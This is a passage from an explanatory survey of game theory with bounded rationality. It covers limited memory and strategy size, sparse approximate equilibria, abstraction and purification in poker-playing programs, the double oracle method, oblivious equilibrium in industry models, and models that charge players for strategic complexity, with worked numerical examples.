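Some kinds of forgetting make games less hard to solve than other kinds do. In games with A-loss recall, every gap in a player's memory comes from forgetting their own moves. The quiz is not such a game, because the player also forgets what the quizmaster showed. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) reports that A-loss recall games can be solved in polynomial time and extends the result to a larger class.

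In games that never end, limiting players' memory can make an impossible problem solvable, though still hard. If players cannot fully observe the state of such a game, finding a nearly optimal strategy may be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke show in *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games* that if the number of players is fixed and each has limited memory, an algorithm using a polynomial amount of storage can decide whether an approximate equilibrium exists. The problem is still NP-hard, even for a single player with no memory.

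### Mixing only a few strategies

Limiting how many pure strategies a player may mix has a much better effect. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, considered players who write down a list of k pure strategies, possibly with repeats, and pick one from the list with equal probability. Suppose two players have n pure strategies each and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Lipton and colleagues proved that some pair of lists is an ε-approximate equilibrium if

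k ≥ 12 ln n / ε².

Their proof uses random sampling:

1. Take any exact equilibrium. Draw k strategies at random from Row's mixture to make Row's list, and k from Column's to make Column's list.
2. Consider one of Row's pure strategies. Its payoff against Column's list is an average of k independent draws, so it is probably close to its payoff against Column's equilibrium mixture. The chance that it is more than ε/2 too high is at most e^(−kε²/2).
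3. The payoff Row gets when both players use their lists is also probably close to Row's equilibrium payoff. The chance that it is off by ε/2 or more is at most 4e^(−kε²/8).
4. At the equilibrium, no pure strategy does better than Row's mixture. If both errors are below ε/2, no pure strategy can do better than Row's list by more than ε. The same reasoning applies to Column.
5. There are only 2n pure strategies to check, while the chance of an error falls exponentially as k grows. A value of k proportional to ln n therefore makes the total chance of any error less than one. At least one draw must be free of errors, and its lists form an approximate equilibrium.

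For an error of 0.1 and a million strategies, the formula gives lists of about 16,600 entries. Multiplying the number of strategies by ten adds only about 2,760 entries. The formula doesn't help in small games, because with fewer than about 11,000 strategies the list would be longer than the strategy set.

The players' payoffs from the lists are also within ε of their equilibrium payoffs. If the players only want payoffs this close, lists of 5/ε² strategies are enough, however large the game is. For an error of 0.1, that is 500 strategies. But these shorter lists need not form even an approximate equilibrium, so Lipton and colleagues suggest that the players could sign a treaty to keep to them and watch for violations.

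With more than two players, the length in the original proof grows roughly with the square of the number of players. *Simple approximate equilibria in large games* later reduced this length, so that it grows only with the logarithms of the numbers of players and actions.

Some games have simple exact equilibria. The rank of a payoff table is the number of linearly independent rows it has. Matching pennies has rank 1, because the second row is the first multiplied by −1. Lipton and colleagues showed that if both players' tables have rank at most r, the game has an equilibrium in which each player mixes at most r + 1 strategies. If r is fixed, one can find an exact equilibrium in polynomial time.

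A similar bound holds for exact equilibria in game trees. As Lipton and colleagues note, Koller and Megiddo proved that every two-player game tree has an equilibrium in which neither player mixes more pure strategies than the tree has endings. A mixed strategy affects the payoffs only through the probability that the player makes all of their own moves on the path to each ending. If the tree has L endings, a simpler mixture has to match L of these probabilities, which gives L linear equations for the probabilities of the pure strategies. If such equations have a nonnegative solution, they have one in which at most L probabilities are positive.

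The game tree of the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma has 64 endings, so neither player needs to mix more than 64 of their two million pure strategies. Sampling would give a list of about 17,500 strategies and an error of 0.1.

These results show that players can randomise simply without losing much, but the strategies on the list may themselves be complicated, since each may be a complete plan for a long game. Players also have to find the right list, and searching through all the lists takes the quasi-polynomial time described earlier.

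### Small machines in large game trees

Small automata limit the complexity of the plans themselves. *Finite State Machines Play Extensive-Form Games* (Černý, Bošanský and An, 2020) adapts them to game trees, where a move available at one point may not exist at another. The machines use general instructions, such as "turn left", that apply at many points. They can also group similar observations, as a poker player might treat all bets within a certain range the same way.

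Černý and colleagues mainly studied games in which a leader, such as a security agency, commits to a strategy and a follower chooses the best reply. Finding the leader's best strategy is easy when the game is given as a payoff table but NP-hard when it is given as a game tree. If the follower is limited to a polynomial number of machines, the method for patrol schedules works again. It solves one linear program for each machine instead of each target, and takes polynomial time.

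This can go badly wrong if the real follower is not so limited. In the following game, the leader goes left or right, and the follower sees this before replying. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower refuses | Follower accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader goes left** | 0, −1 | 1, 1 |
| **Leader goes right** | −100, 1 | 2, −1 |

An unrestricted follower accepts after left and refuses after right, so the leader should go left and earn 1. A follower with a one-state machine must give the same reply to both moves. If the leader goes each way half the time, this follower averages zero whether it accepts or refuses. By the usual convention, an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, so the leader expects to earn 1.5. But a real follower would refuse after right, and the leader would lose 49.5 on average.

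Černý and colleagues solve this problem by requiring the machine's reply to be the best in the full game as well. The leader may then miss a better strategy, but it will get the payoff it expects, given the same convention about ties.

The method was tested on a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a computer network. In one version, the attacker had about 430 million pure strategies. The method used roughly 190 of them and came within 0.12 percent of the defender's best payoff. Across all versions, it was typically 45 times faster than an exact method. Randomly chosen sets of the same number of strategies typically gave errors more than six times larger, so the strategies selected by the machines were useful. An existing heuristic method had almost no error but typically took about three times as long.

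Small machines also helped in zero-sum games. In a larger version of the network game, the method found a strategy with low exploitability within eight minutes, while a memory-saving variant of CFR took about an hour to match it. Both kinds of test game suit machines because similar moves tend to be about equally good regardless of what happened earlier. On randomly generated games, the method was still fast, but its errors were larger.

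Restricting strategies does not make every kind of equilibrium easier to find. Černý and colleagues proved that finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with three or more players remains FIXP-hard even when the players use machines of limited size.

### Players with short programs

A modeller can also limit the length of a player's program instead of the number of states in an automaton. *Modeling rational agents with limited capability*, a 2024 MIT thesis by Jia, studies players who write their strategies in a small programming language, with more capable players allowed longer programs. Jia proves that in games based on congestion, it is computationally hard to determine whether a player benefits from being more capable.

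The earlier example of Ann and Bob driving to work shows how greater capability can hurt both players. Suppose their navigation programs can handle only routes with two roads, so neither can use the free link between North and South. Their starting routes, which cost 8 and 9, are then an equilibrium. Now suppose first Ann and then Bob gets a program that can handle three roads. Each upgrade lowers the cost for the driver who gets it, who can now take the link, but after both upgrades each driver has a cost of 10.

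A restriction can also help a player by making a commitment credible. Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together, but Ann prefers Bach and Bob prefers Stravinsky. If Ann can go only to the Bach concert, Bob does best by joining her. Bowling and Veloso note that in a zero-sum game, a restriction never benefits the player who has it.

Jia also identified a class of congestion games in which greater capability always helps the player who gains it. If some resources in these games become more valuable as more players use them, raising everyone's capability by one level increases the players' total payoff.

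## What is lost when a large game is solved with simplified strategies?

Analysts who want the full-rationality answer to a large game often also restrict strategies, because the complete game is too big to solve. They are not assuming that the players are limited in the same way. If a poker program treats two similar hands alike to save memory, its opponents can still tell them apart. The test of the resulting strategy is how well it does in the original game.

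### Shrinking a poker game

A smaller game built to stand in for a larger one is an abstraction. Sandholm (2015), in *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games*, describes abstraction as, at bottom, a restriction on the players' strategy sets. For poker, it works in four steps:

1. Sort similar hands into groups, and make the player act the same way with every hand in a group.
2. Keep only a few of the possible bet sizes.
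3. Find an equilibrium of this smaller game, usually with counterfactual regret minimisation.
4. Play the resulting strategy in the real game, and treat any bet the small game lacks as one that it has.

In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*, Billings, Burch and colleagues shrank two-player limit hold'em by a factor of 100 billion and sorted each player's hands into only six or seven groups. Allowing three bets per round instead of four hardly affected play, but allowing only two changed the solution radically. Most of the solution's bluffs came from a group containing weak hands that could become strong. The paper calls its strategies "pseudo-optimal" because nothing guaranteed that they were close to an equilibrium.

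Hands that win equally often are not always similar. A pair of sixes and a suited king and queen each beat a random hand about 63 percent of the time, but the sixes usually end up with roughly that strength, while the king and queen tend to become either strong or weak. *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Burch and colleagues, 2013) therefore compares the whole range of strengths a hand might end up with. By this measure, a pair of sixes is closer to a pair of fours than to the king and queen, even though the fours win only 57 percent of the time.

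Translating bets is also tricky. Suppose the pot is $100, the small game allows bets of $100 and $900, and the opponent bets $500. Treating this as either bet with equal probability sounds reasonable, but Sandholm reports that such a rule is highly exploitable. He and Sam Ganzfried proposed a different one. If A and B are the nearest allowed bets and x is the actual bet, all measured in pots, the program treats x as A with probability

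(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)).

Here A = 1, B = 9 and x = 5, so the program treats the bet as $100 one time in six and as $900 the rest of the time. Most leading teams adopted the rule.

### Lossless and lossy abstraction

Some hands can be merged without losing anything. Before any shared cards appear, the ace and king of hearts are worth as much as the ace and king of spades. Merging hands that match when the suits are relabeled reduces the 1,326 possible starting hands to 169. An abstraction is lossless if an equilibrium of the small game is also an equilibrium of the original. Lossless abstraction was enough to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a simplified poker game with 3.1 billion nodes, but it leaves most larger games too big to solve.

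Lossy abstraction treats different situations as the same. In the simplest case, the analyst changes only the payoffs and keeps every strategy. If no payoff is wrong by more than δ, a player at an equilibrium of the simplified game can gain at most 2δ by deviating in the original. For example, rounding payoffs to the nearest dollar changes each one by at most 50 cents, so it can cost a player at most a dollar. Removing strategies is more dangerous, because the solution then doesn't account for what an opponent could do with them.

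### Why a more detailed game can give a worse strategy

Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, illustrate the danger with a zero-sum game. The table shows Row's payoffs:

| | Column: a | Column: b | Column: c | Column: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **Row: B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, Row should play B eight times in nine, which guarantees an expected payoff of about 5.33. If an analyst leaves out c and d, Row has many equilibrium strategies, all of which involve playing B at least five-eighths of the time. In the full game, these strategies guarantee between 3.75 and about 5.33.

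Now suppose the analyst puts c back, which makes the small game more accurate. Because c does well against B, Row now plays B only six times in eleven. But d does well against A and is still missing from the small game. In the full game, Row's new strategy guarantees only 3.27, less than any of the strategies from the cruder game guarantees.

Giving Row more options in the simplified game can also weaken the strategy's guarantee in the full game. If the simplified game allows Row only B and Column only c, Row's strategy guarantees 5 in the full game. If the analyst then allows A, Row switches to it to earn 8 against c, and the guarantee falls to zero.

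Waugh and colleagues found the same problem in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and one shared card appears after the first round of betting. They solved versions that hid different information from the players and then measured how much a perfect opponent could win from the first player's strategy in the full game. In this table, losses are in thousandths of a small bet per hand:

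| What the player knows about the private card | What the opponent knows about theirs | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (full game) | Everything (full game) | 0 |
| Nothing | Everything (full game) | 219 |
| Whether it is a king | Whether it is a king | 272 |
| Its rank | Its rank | 360 |
| Everything (full game) | Nothing | 460 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 756 |

Players learn only whether the shared card matches their private card, except where the table says "full game". Letting both players tell jacks from queens raised exploitability from 272 to 360. A player who knew nothing about their own card but prepared for an unrestricted opponent was less exploitable than a fully informed player who prepared for an opponent who knew nothing about their own card.

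The effect of adding bet sizes was just as unpredictable. In a no-limit version, a strategy from a game in which all-in was the only bet had an exploitability of 238. Adding a pot-sized bet raised exploitability to 373, and then adding half-pot and double-pot bets lowered it to 94.

Waugh and colleagues proved that adding detail to a player's own strategy never hurts if the opponent keeps the complete strategy set. In that case, an equilibrium strategy gives the player the best worst-case result of all their available strategies, and adding options cannot make that result worse.

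They expected these failures to be common in larger poker games. But Sandholm reports that in limit hold'em, more detailed abstractions generally gave strategies that were less exploitable and did better against other programs. Researchers have also proved limits on how much a strategy from an abstraction can lose. A 2014 result by Christian Kroer and Sandholm covers all game trees with perfect recall.

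### Preparing for an unrestricted opponent

A program can also do worse in the full game by solving the small one too precisely. In *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) report that as their program approached an equilibrium of the small game, its strategy could become more exploitable in the full game. They compare this to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits its data so closely that it predicts new cases badly.

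One remedy is to restrict only the player whose strategy is wanted to simplified strategies. The opponent uses the full game and plays a best reply in the part of the game tree under consideration. The program computes these replies as needed and then discards them, so it never has to store a complete strategy for the opponent.

With the best abstraction Johanson and colleagues tested in 2013, this method reduced exploitability from 282 to 65 thousandths of a big blind per game. Both strategies came from the same restricted set, so most of the original loss was due to restricting the opponent rather than a lack of good strategies for the player. But strategies from this method tend to lose slightly to the more exploitable ones. The method also has to go through parts of the full game repeatedly, which may be impractical in games much larger than limit hold'em.

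### Forgetting on purpose

A poker program can make better use of its memory if it discards details that no longer matter. Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing*, give the example of a player holding a king and a three. Before the shared cards appear, the program may distinguish this hand from a king and a four. If the first three shared cards are a king, a jack and a nine, the difference is very unlikely to matter, but a program with perfect recall has to keep distinguishing the two hands.

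Johanson and colleagues compared poker programs with about 57 million decision points each. The programs with perfect recall split starting hands into ten groups, then split each group into ten more at every later stage. The programs with imperfect recall distinguished all 169 starting hands and used 9,000 groups at each later stage. A perfect-recall program of the same size that distinguished every starting hand could have split each group into only four at each later stage.

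All six forgetful programs beat all six programs with perfect recall. In five of six comparisons, forgetting also made the least exploitable strategy an abstraction allowed harder to exploit. The benefit came from using the saved memory well. In one test, a forgetful program that kept the same number of groups at each stage was slightly more exploitable than its counterpart with perfect recall.

Imperfect recall can help a lot in no-limit poker. In *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall*, Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues report that a program with imperfect recall beat one with perfect recall whose strategy was about five times larger. In limit poker, imperfect recall alone made little difference. The researchers suggest that the current strength of a hand matters more when a player may have to respond to an all-in bet.

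These results lack the usual guarantees. A game with forgetful players may have no equilibrium and can be NP-hard to solve (see the previous section). Researchers have proved that counterfactual regret minimisation works for some kinds of forgetting, but Johanson and colleagues note that the proofs do not cover the abstractions typically used in poker.

### Removing unlikely moves

An equilibrium of a simplified game may assign precise probabilities to moves that are useful only because of what the simplification leaves out. Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012) tested two ways to remove such moves in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*. Purification always chooses the most likely move. Thresholding deletes moves below a set probability, such as 15 percent, and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

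One experiment used 1.5 million random zero-sum games with four strategies per player, each solved after deleting one strategy for each player. Purification, which means always playing the action the solution makes most probable, improved the result against an opponent playing an equilibrium of the full game in 17 percent of games and worsened it in 11 percent. In Leduc hold'em, it helped 19 of 24 strategies. One strategy's loss fell from 46 thousandths of a small bet per hand to 2 thousandths.

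A program that used purification won the total-winnings event for two-player no-limit hold'em at the 2010 computer poker competition. It beat an otherwise identical program that used thresholding at 15 percent.

A purified strategy is more predictable, which can make it easier to exploit. In the small poker game described earlier, Ann's equilibrium strategy bluffs with the 1 a third of the time and wins about 22 cents a game. Purification would stop her from bluffing, so Bob could safely fold whenever she bet, and her average winnings would fall to zero.

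Purification reduced the exploitability of one real poker program, GS6, from 464 to 350 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but raised that of another, Hyperborean, from 235 to 437. Thresholding at 15 percent reduced GS6's exploitability from 464 to 318. Ganzfried and colleagues suggest that removing unlikely moves helps more when the abstraction is crude.

Purification can also choose the wrong kind of move. Suppose a strategy folds 40 percent of the time and makes each of three similar raises 20 percent of the time. Plain purification always folds, even though the original strategy raises 60 percent of the time. Brown and colleagues therefore group similar moves before rounding their probabilities. Their program, Tartanian7, won the 2014 competition.

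### Solving the endgame again

A poker program can use a crude strategy for most of a hand and then solve the rest in more detail once play reaches a particular situation. This also corrects errors that arise when the program treats an opponent's bet as one of the sizes in its simplified game. *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) gives the example of an opponent who bets 10,000 chips into a pot of 5,000. If the program treats the bet as 5,000 and calls, it will continue as if the pot contained 15,000 chips instead of 25,000. Solving the endgame again lets it use the correct amount.

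The method improved the program's results against the two strongest programs from the 2013 competition in hands that reached the last round of betting. The gain was 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand (margin of error 50) against one opponent and 29 (margin of error 25) against the other.

But the new strategy can be much worse, even if both parts of the game are solved exactly. Suppose Ann secretly chooses rock, paper or scissors, and Bob then chooses without seeing her move. Bob solves his part again, assuming Ann chose each move a third of the time. Every reply then earns zero on average, so a solver may return the strategy of always playing rock. If Ann knows this, she can win every time with paper.

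The safe methods mentioned earlier avoid this by requiring that the new strategy give the opponent no more than the old one did, no matter what the opponent has done or holds. In this example, rock, paper and scissors must each earn Ann at most zero. Bob can meet all three requirements only by playing each move a third of the time.

### Adding strategies until none helps

The double oracle method, published by Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum in 2003, starts with a few strategies and adds more as needed. It finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies, then looks for each player's best reply in the full game. If either reply does better, the method adds it to the restricted game and repeats.

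Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 100. If one number is exactly one higher than the other, the player who named it wins a dollar. If it is higher by two or more, that player loses two dollars. Equal numbers are a draw. The method starts with both players restricted to 1:

| Round | Numbers allowed | Equilibrium strategy | Best reply in the full game | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
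| 1 | 1 | Always 1 | 2 | $1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | Always 2 | 3 | $1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 | None does better than a draw | $0 |

In the third round, naming 4 would lose $1.25 on average, and any higher number would lose $2. The players therefore have an equilibrium of the full game, even though the restricted game contains only three of its 100 numbers.

Unlike a fixed abstraction, this method measures its own error, because the best replies show how much an unrestricted opponent could gain. Exploitability may rise when the method adds a strategy, but the method stops only when neither player can gain by changing strategy, which must eventually happen if the full game is finite.

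The method is useful only if best replies are easy to find and the equilibrium needs few strategies. Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2024 that the method can take exponentially many rounds in some game trees if ties between equally good choices are broken unfavourably.

In very large games, even a best reply may be too hard to calculate. In 2017 Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles, which train a program by trial and error to find a good reply and estimate payoffs by simulating games. This method can handle much larger games than exact calculation can, but it does not guarantee a best reply, so a better one may still exist when training fails to find it.

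### Responding to an average firm

Economists face a similar problem when they model an industry with many firms. In a standard model, firms invest to improve their products, and weak firms leave while new ones enter. Each firm's best investment depends on its own quality and on how many rivals are at each quality level. With ten levels, there are about 10 million ways to distribute 20 firms among them and about 12.6 billion ways to distribute 50.

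In 2008 Gabriel Weintraub, Lanier Benkard and Benjamin Van Roy proposed a simpler solution called oblivious equilibrium. Each firm responds only to its own quality level and to the long-run average number of firms at each level, so with ten levels its strategy has to cover only ten situations. An economist guesses these averages, finds the best strategy for a single firm facing them, and calculates the averages that would result if every firm used that strategy. The economist then adjusts the guess until the two sets of averages agree.

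A simplified strategy loses less profit when there are many firms, because chance differences between firms tend to cancel out. Suppose each firm independently has a high-quality product half the time. The share of high-quality firms typically differs from one half by about 25 percentage points with four firms, but by about five with 100. Near the best investment, the profit lost through a small mistake is roughly proportional to the square of the mistake, so a mistake five times smaller makes the loss about 25 times smaller.

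Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy proved that as the market and the number of firms grow, the gain from tracking every rival approaches zero, provided the industry does not become too concentrated. If one firm always makes half the sales, changes in its position still affect all the others, however many small firms there are. For concentrated industries, Bar Ifrach and Weintraub later developed a version in which firms track the few dominant firms individually and use summary statistics for the rest.

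The basic method also fails in a recession, because a recession affects all firms at once and its effects do not average out. Each firm's strategy then has to depend on the state of the economy as well as on the firm's own quality.

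## What changes if complex strategies are costly instead of forbidden?

A limit on complexity lets players use any strategy up to some size without penalty and rules out anything larger. The main alternative allows every strategy but subtracts a penalty for complexity from players' payoffs, so a complicated strategy is worth using only if it gains enough to offset the penalty.

### The factoring game

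*An Approach to Bounded Rationality* (Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, 2006) begins with a game in which Ann chooses a large whole number and Bob tries to find its prime factors. If he succeeds, Ann pays him a dollar, and if he fails, he pays her a dollar. A player with no limit on calculation can factor any number, so the full-rationality model predicts that Bob always wins. In practice, if factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, Ann can win almost every time by choosing a long random number.

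Their model subtracts the cost of a player's strategy from the payoff. If p(s, t) is what a player gets from strategy s when the opponent uses t, the player's net payoff is

p(s, t) − c(s).

The cost c(s) can stand for money, time, effort or the number of states in an automaton. It must depend only on the player's own strategy, so it can't represent, for example, the cost of renting a computer by the hour if the opponent's moves affect how long the computer runs.

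Suppose two people are preparing for a computer chess match with a $100,000 prize. Each can buy program A for $10,000 or the stronger program B for $50,000. White wins 55 percent of the time if both use A and 51 percent if both use B. If only one player has B, that player wins 93 percent of the time as White and 87 percent as Black. The table shows expected net payoffs in thousands of dollars, with White's first:

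| | Black buys A | Black buys B |
|---|---|---|
| **White buys A** | 45, 35 | 3, 37 |
| **White buys B** | 43, −3 | 1, −1 |

Program B costs $40,000 more than A. It raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points, which is worth $38,000, and Black's by 42 points, which is worth $42,000. White therefore buys A and Black buys B. White then loses 87 percent of the time, despite having the advantage when both players have equally good programs.

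### What survives in zero-sum and congestion games

The players in the chess example compete for a fixed prize, but the total they take home depends on what they spend on their programs, so the game might seem hard to solve. Ben-Sasson and colleagues restore a fixed total by imagining that each player pays the cost of their program to the opponent. What a player receives this way depends only on the opponent's choice of program, so best replies and equilibria stay the same. Linear programming can therefore still find an equilibrium quickly from the payoff table, and fictitious play and regret-based learning still lead to one.

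But the players' equilibrium payoffs may no longer be unique. In one of the paper's examples, Row has two equilibrium strategies that are equally good for Row, but Column gets 4 under one and 3 under the other.

Complexity costs are also easy to add to congestion games. In the earlier example, Ann and Bob started on two-road routes that cost 8 and 9, but both ended up on three-road routes that cost 10 each. Suppose following a three-road route takes extra effort worth 1.5. Ann would save only 1 by switching, so she stays where she is, and so does Bob. Their starting routes are now an equilibrium, and both are better off than when the longer route took no effort. If the effort is worth less than 1, they both switch as before. In general, if each driver's effort is added to the total used in Rosenthal's proof, each switch lowers the new total by exactly what the driver saves, effort included,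 so the drivers must still eventually stop switching.

### Making time expensive

Ben-Sasson and colleagues left the factoring game unsolved. Fortnow and Santhanam solved it in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) by making payoffs shrink as a player computes. After t steps, a payoff is multiplied by (1 − δ)^t, where δ is smaller for a player with a faster computer. If Bob's prize halves every second, taking a tenth of a second to factor a number reduces it by about 7 percent. If he needs a minute, the prize falls to about a billionth of a billionth of its original value, so he may as well guess.

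They then considered what happens as both players' computers get faster while each player's discount rate stays within a fixed power of the other's. If a polynomial-time method can factor numbers on average, Bob always wins. If there is a quick way to generate numbers that are hard to factor on average, the game has an equilibrium in which Ann wins. So the outcome depends on how hard factoring is, as it should.

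A time limit could also make Ann win, but Fortnow and Santhanam object that it makes small differences decisive. If Bob has 100 seconds and needs 101, he gets nothing, although one more second should hardly matter.

Discounting can create an equilibrium in a game that has none. If two players each name a whole number and the larger one wins a pot of money, there is no equilibrium without discounting, because each player always wants to name a larger number than the other. With discounting, there is an equilibrium in which both spend so long writing down enormous numbers that the pot is worth nothing to either. This prediction is odd, but it resembles contests in which rivals use up the whole prize trying to outdo each other.

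### When players prefer simpler machines

The best-known model of costly complexity uses a cost so small that it matters only when payoffs tie. In *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Abreu and Rubinstein, 1988), each player chooses an automaton to play a game that repeats forever. Players want the highest average payoff, and if two automata earn the same, they choose the one with fewer states.

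Even a tiny preference for strategies with fewer states can destroy some familiar ways of cooperating in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When two players use tit-for-tat, neither ever reaches the state that defects, so each can drop that state and always cooperate without losing any payoff. But once one player does, the other can defect without retaliation.

Cooperation is still possible if the players use their threats at the start. Rubinstein describes a machine that does this:

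| State | Move | Next state if the other player cooperates | Next state if the other player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show off (start) | Defect | Show off | Cooperate |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Show off |

If two players both use this machine, they defect once and then cooperate forever, so each averages 3. Neither can do better with any other machine. Dropping a state lowers a player's average, because against this machine always defecting averages 2.5 and always cooperating gets 0.

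A preference for simplicity rules out many other outcomes. Without it, the players can reach almost any pair of average payoffs that gives each of them at least 1, but with it, only two kinds of cycle remain. In one, the players combine rounds of mutual cooperation with rounds of mutual defection, and both earn the same average payoff, between 1 and 3. In the other, they take turns being the only one to defect, and their average payoffs add up to 4.

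To see why, suppose that Ann always cooperates, while Bob cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. Ann would average 1.5 and Bob 3.5. Ann needs to keep track of the rounds to punish Bob if he defects too often. The proof shows that in equilibrium both machines have the same number of states and use a different state in every round of the cycle. But Ann makes the same move in both rounds, and her machine can tell from Bob's move which round it has just played. She can therefore replace two states with one, so these strategies are not an equilibrium. In equilibrium, if one player makes the same move in two rounds of the cycle, the other must do so too.

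The results depend on how players simplify. Rubinstein (1986) required players to drop any state they stop using, even if they needed it at the start. The showing-off state then disappears, and the players can no longer sustain mutual cooperation. Hubie Chen's *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* (2010) instead assumes more cautious players, who do not simplify if this would tempt the other player to deviate. A pair of players who cooperate until the first defection and then defect forever fails Abreu and Rubinstein's test but passes Chen's.

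### Charging for every state

Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, found that players can reach the lost outcomes again if each automaton state costs a small amount c and players may also choose their automaton at random. As c approaches zero, they can reach every pair of average payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma that gives each player more than 1. Charging for states without allowing random choices would leave the smaller set of outcomes unchanged.

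In the paper's equilibrium, the players first defect for a long time, which proves that they can punish each other. They then play a long fixed pattern, which the paper compares to small talk between strangers, and finally repeat a cycle that gives the payoffs they want. To save states, each player's machine reuses some from the small-talk stage in this final cycle.

A reused state has to accept both cooperation and defection, so an opponent who knew which states were reused could exploit them. Each player therefore chooses at random which states to reuse. The opponent could find them only by building a much larger machine, and the extra states would cost more than they earned. If states were free, as they nearly are for Abreu and Rubinstein's players, the opponent would build the larger machine for any gain, however small.

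One of the paper's examples is a six-round cycle that gives the players average payoffs of about 1.17 and 3.17. With the proof's bounds on c, each machine needs about 25 million states. The theorem makes it hard to argue that costly memory rules out particular outcomes, but machines this large make it an implausible account of how people reach them.

The model also has no penalty for choosing at random, although Abreu and Rubinstein had objected that randomizing is itself complex. In another version of the paper, Hernández and Solan (2018) answer with the example of employers who train salespeople and buyers. An employer has the resources to think carefully about which training to give, while the employee only has to follow it. The randomness may also come from uncertainty about which of many differently trained people an employee will meet.

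### Charging for randomness

If randomising does have a cost, there may be no equilibrium. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) shows this with rock-paper-scissors. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Playing a fixed move costs 1 and randomising costs 2.

If Ann randomises, some fixed move does at least as well against Bob's strategy and costs 1 less, so she should switch to it. The same is true of Bob, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one is not winning and would gain by changing to the move that beats the other, so the game has no equilibrium.

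In Ben-Sasson and colleagues' model, rock-paper-scissors keeps its usual equilibrium. Each pure strategy has a cost, and a mixed strategy costs the average of the pure strategies in it. If rock, paper and scissors each cost 1, choosing among them at random also costs 1, so a player saves nothing by settling on one. Subtracting the costs from the payoffs gives a new payoff table, and Nash's theorem applies to it.

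A game can lack an equilibrium even when there is no separate penalty for randomizing. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation are free and later ones are not, and the only source of randomness is a fair coin. After T tosses, every outcome's probability is a whole number divided by 2^T, so no fixed number of tosses can give rock, paper and scissors the probability of exactly one third each that equilibrium requires. A player could toss the coin twice, assign three of the four results to rock, paper and scissors, and start again after the fourth. But there is no limit on how long this might take, so the player can't be certain of finishing within the free steps.

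This second problem matters little in practice. A player who gives up after 10,000 tosses and plays rock still plays so close to the equilibrium that the opponent can gain almost nothing. But when a player loses a whole point for randomising, either player can gain a point by abandoning the usual strategy.

Halpern and Pass proved that an equilibrium exists under these conditions:

- The players choose from a finite set of programs that do not randomise, or choose among these programs at random.
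- Each player has only finitely many possible pieces of private information.
- A computer can calculate the game's payoffs and probabilities to any desired accuracy.
- Randomising is free, so a random choice of program costs only as much as the program selected.

The third condition is included because the players are computers, and the equilibrium that Nash's theorem guarantees might use probabilities that no program can produce. Halpern and Pass show that under these conditions, at least one equilibrium uses probabilities that a program can produce.

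### A small charge for counting

A penalty for using memory also explains cooperation more simply than the business-card scheme described earlier. Halpern and Pass use a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, N, in which defecting against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3. Payoffs in round m are multiplied by δ^m, with δ between 0.5 and 1. A player sees the other's previous move automatically, so tit-for-tat needs no memory, but counting the rounds requires it. Defecting only in the last round gains 2δ^N. If the penalty for memory is at least that large and there are more than two rounds, both players using tit-for-tat is an equilibrium.

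For δ = 0.9 and a hundred rounds, a charge of about 0.00005 is enough to sustain cooperation. For ten rounds, it has to be about 0.7, nearly a quarter of the payoff from cooperating in the first round. The model therefore explains cooperation well in long games but poorly in short ones, as do limits on automata. Unlike a limit of 99 states, it also suggests a direct test. If people cooperate because counting is a nuisance, they should defect more often at the end when a screen shows how many rounds remain.

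### Computing agents that use less than their full power

Equilibrium can also fail when strategies cost nothing but players cannot randomise among them. In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) consider agents that commit to a repeating sequence of moves, which can be longer for agents with more computing power. The classic no-trade theorem holds that rational traders with the same prior beliefs should not trade just because they have different private information. Li and Deng ask whether limits on computation could make them trade anyway.

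If both agents have to use their full power, a slight difference in power helps bring them close to equilibrium. Suppose Ann repeats heads, tails and Bob repeats heads, tails, tails in matching pennies. Over six rounds, each of Ann's moves meets each of Bob's exactly once, as if both were randomising. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, neither could gain more than 1/6 a round by switching to another sequence of the same length, and this gain can approach zero as the sequences get longer. But if Ann's and Bob's sequences were equally long, either player could choose one that wins every round.

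If the agents may use less than their full power, matching pennies has no equilibrium, however powerful they are. Suppose Ann's sequence is at least as long as Bob's and she wins a fraction x of rounds. She could switch to a sequence as short as his and win every round, gaining 1 − x. Bob could reverse all his moves and win a fraction x instead of 1 − x, gaining 2x − 1. At least one of these gains is always 1/3 or more.

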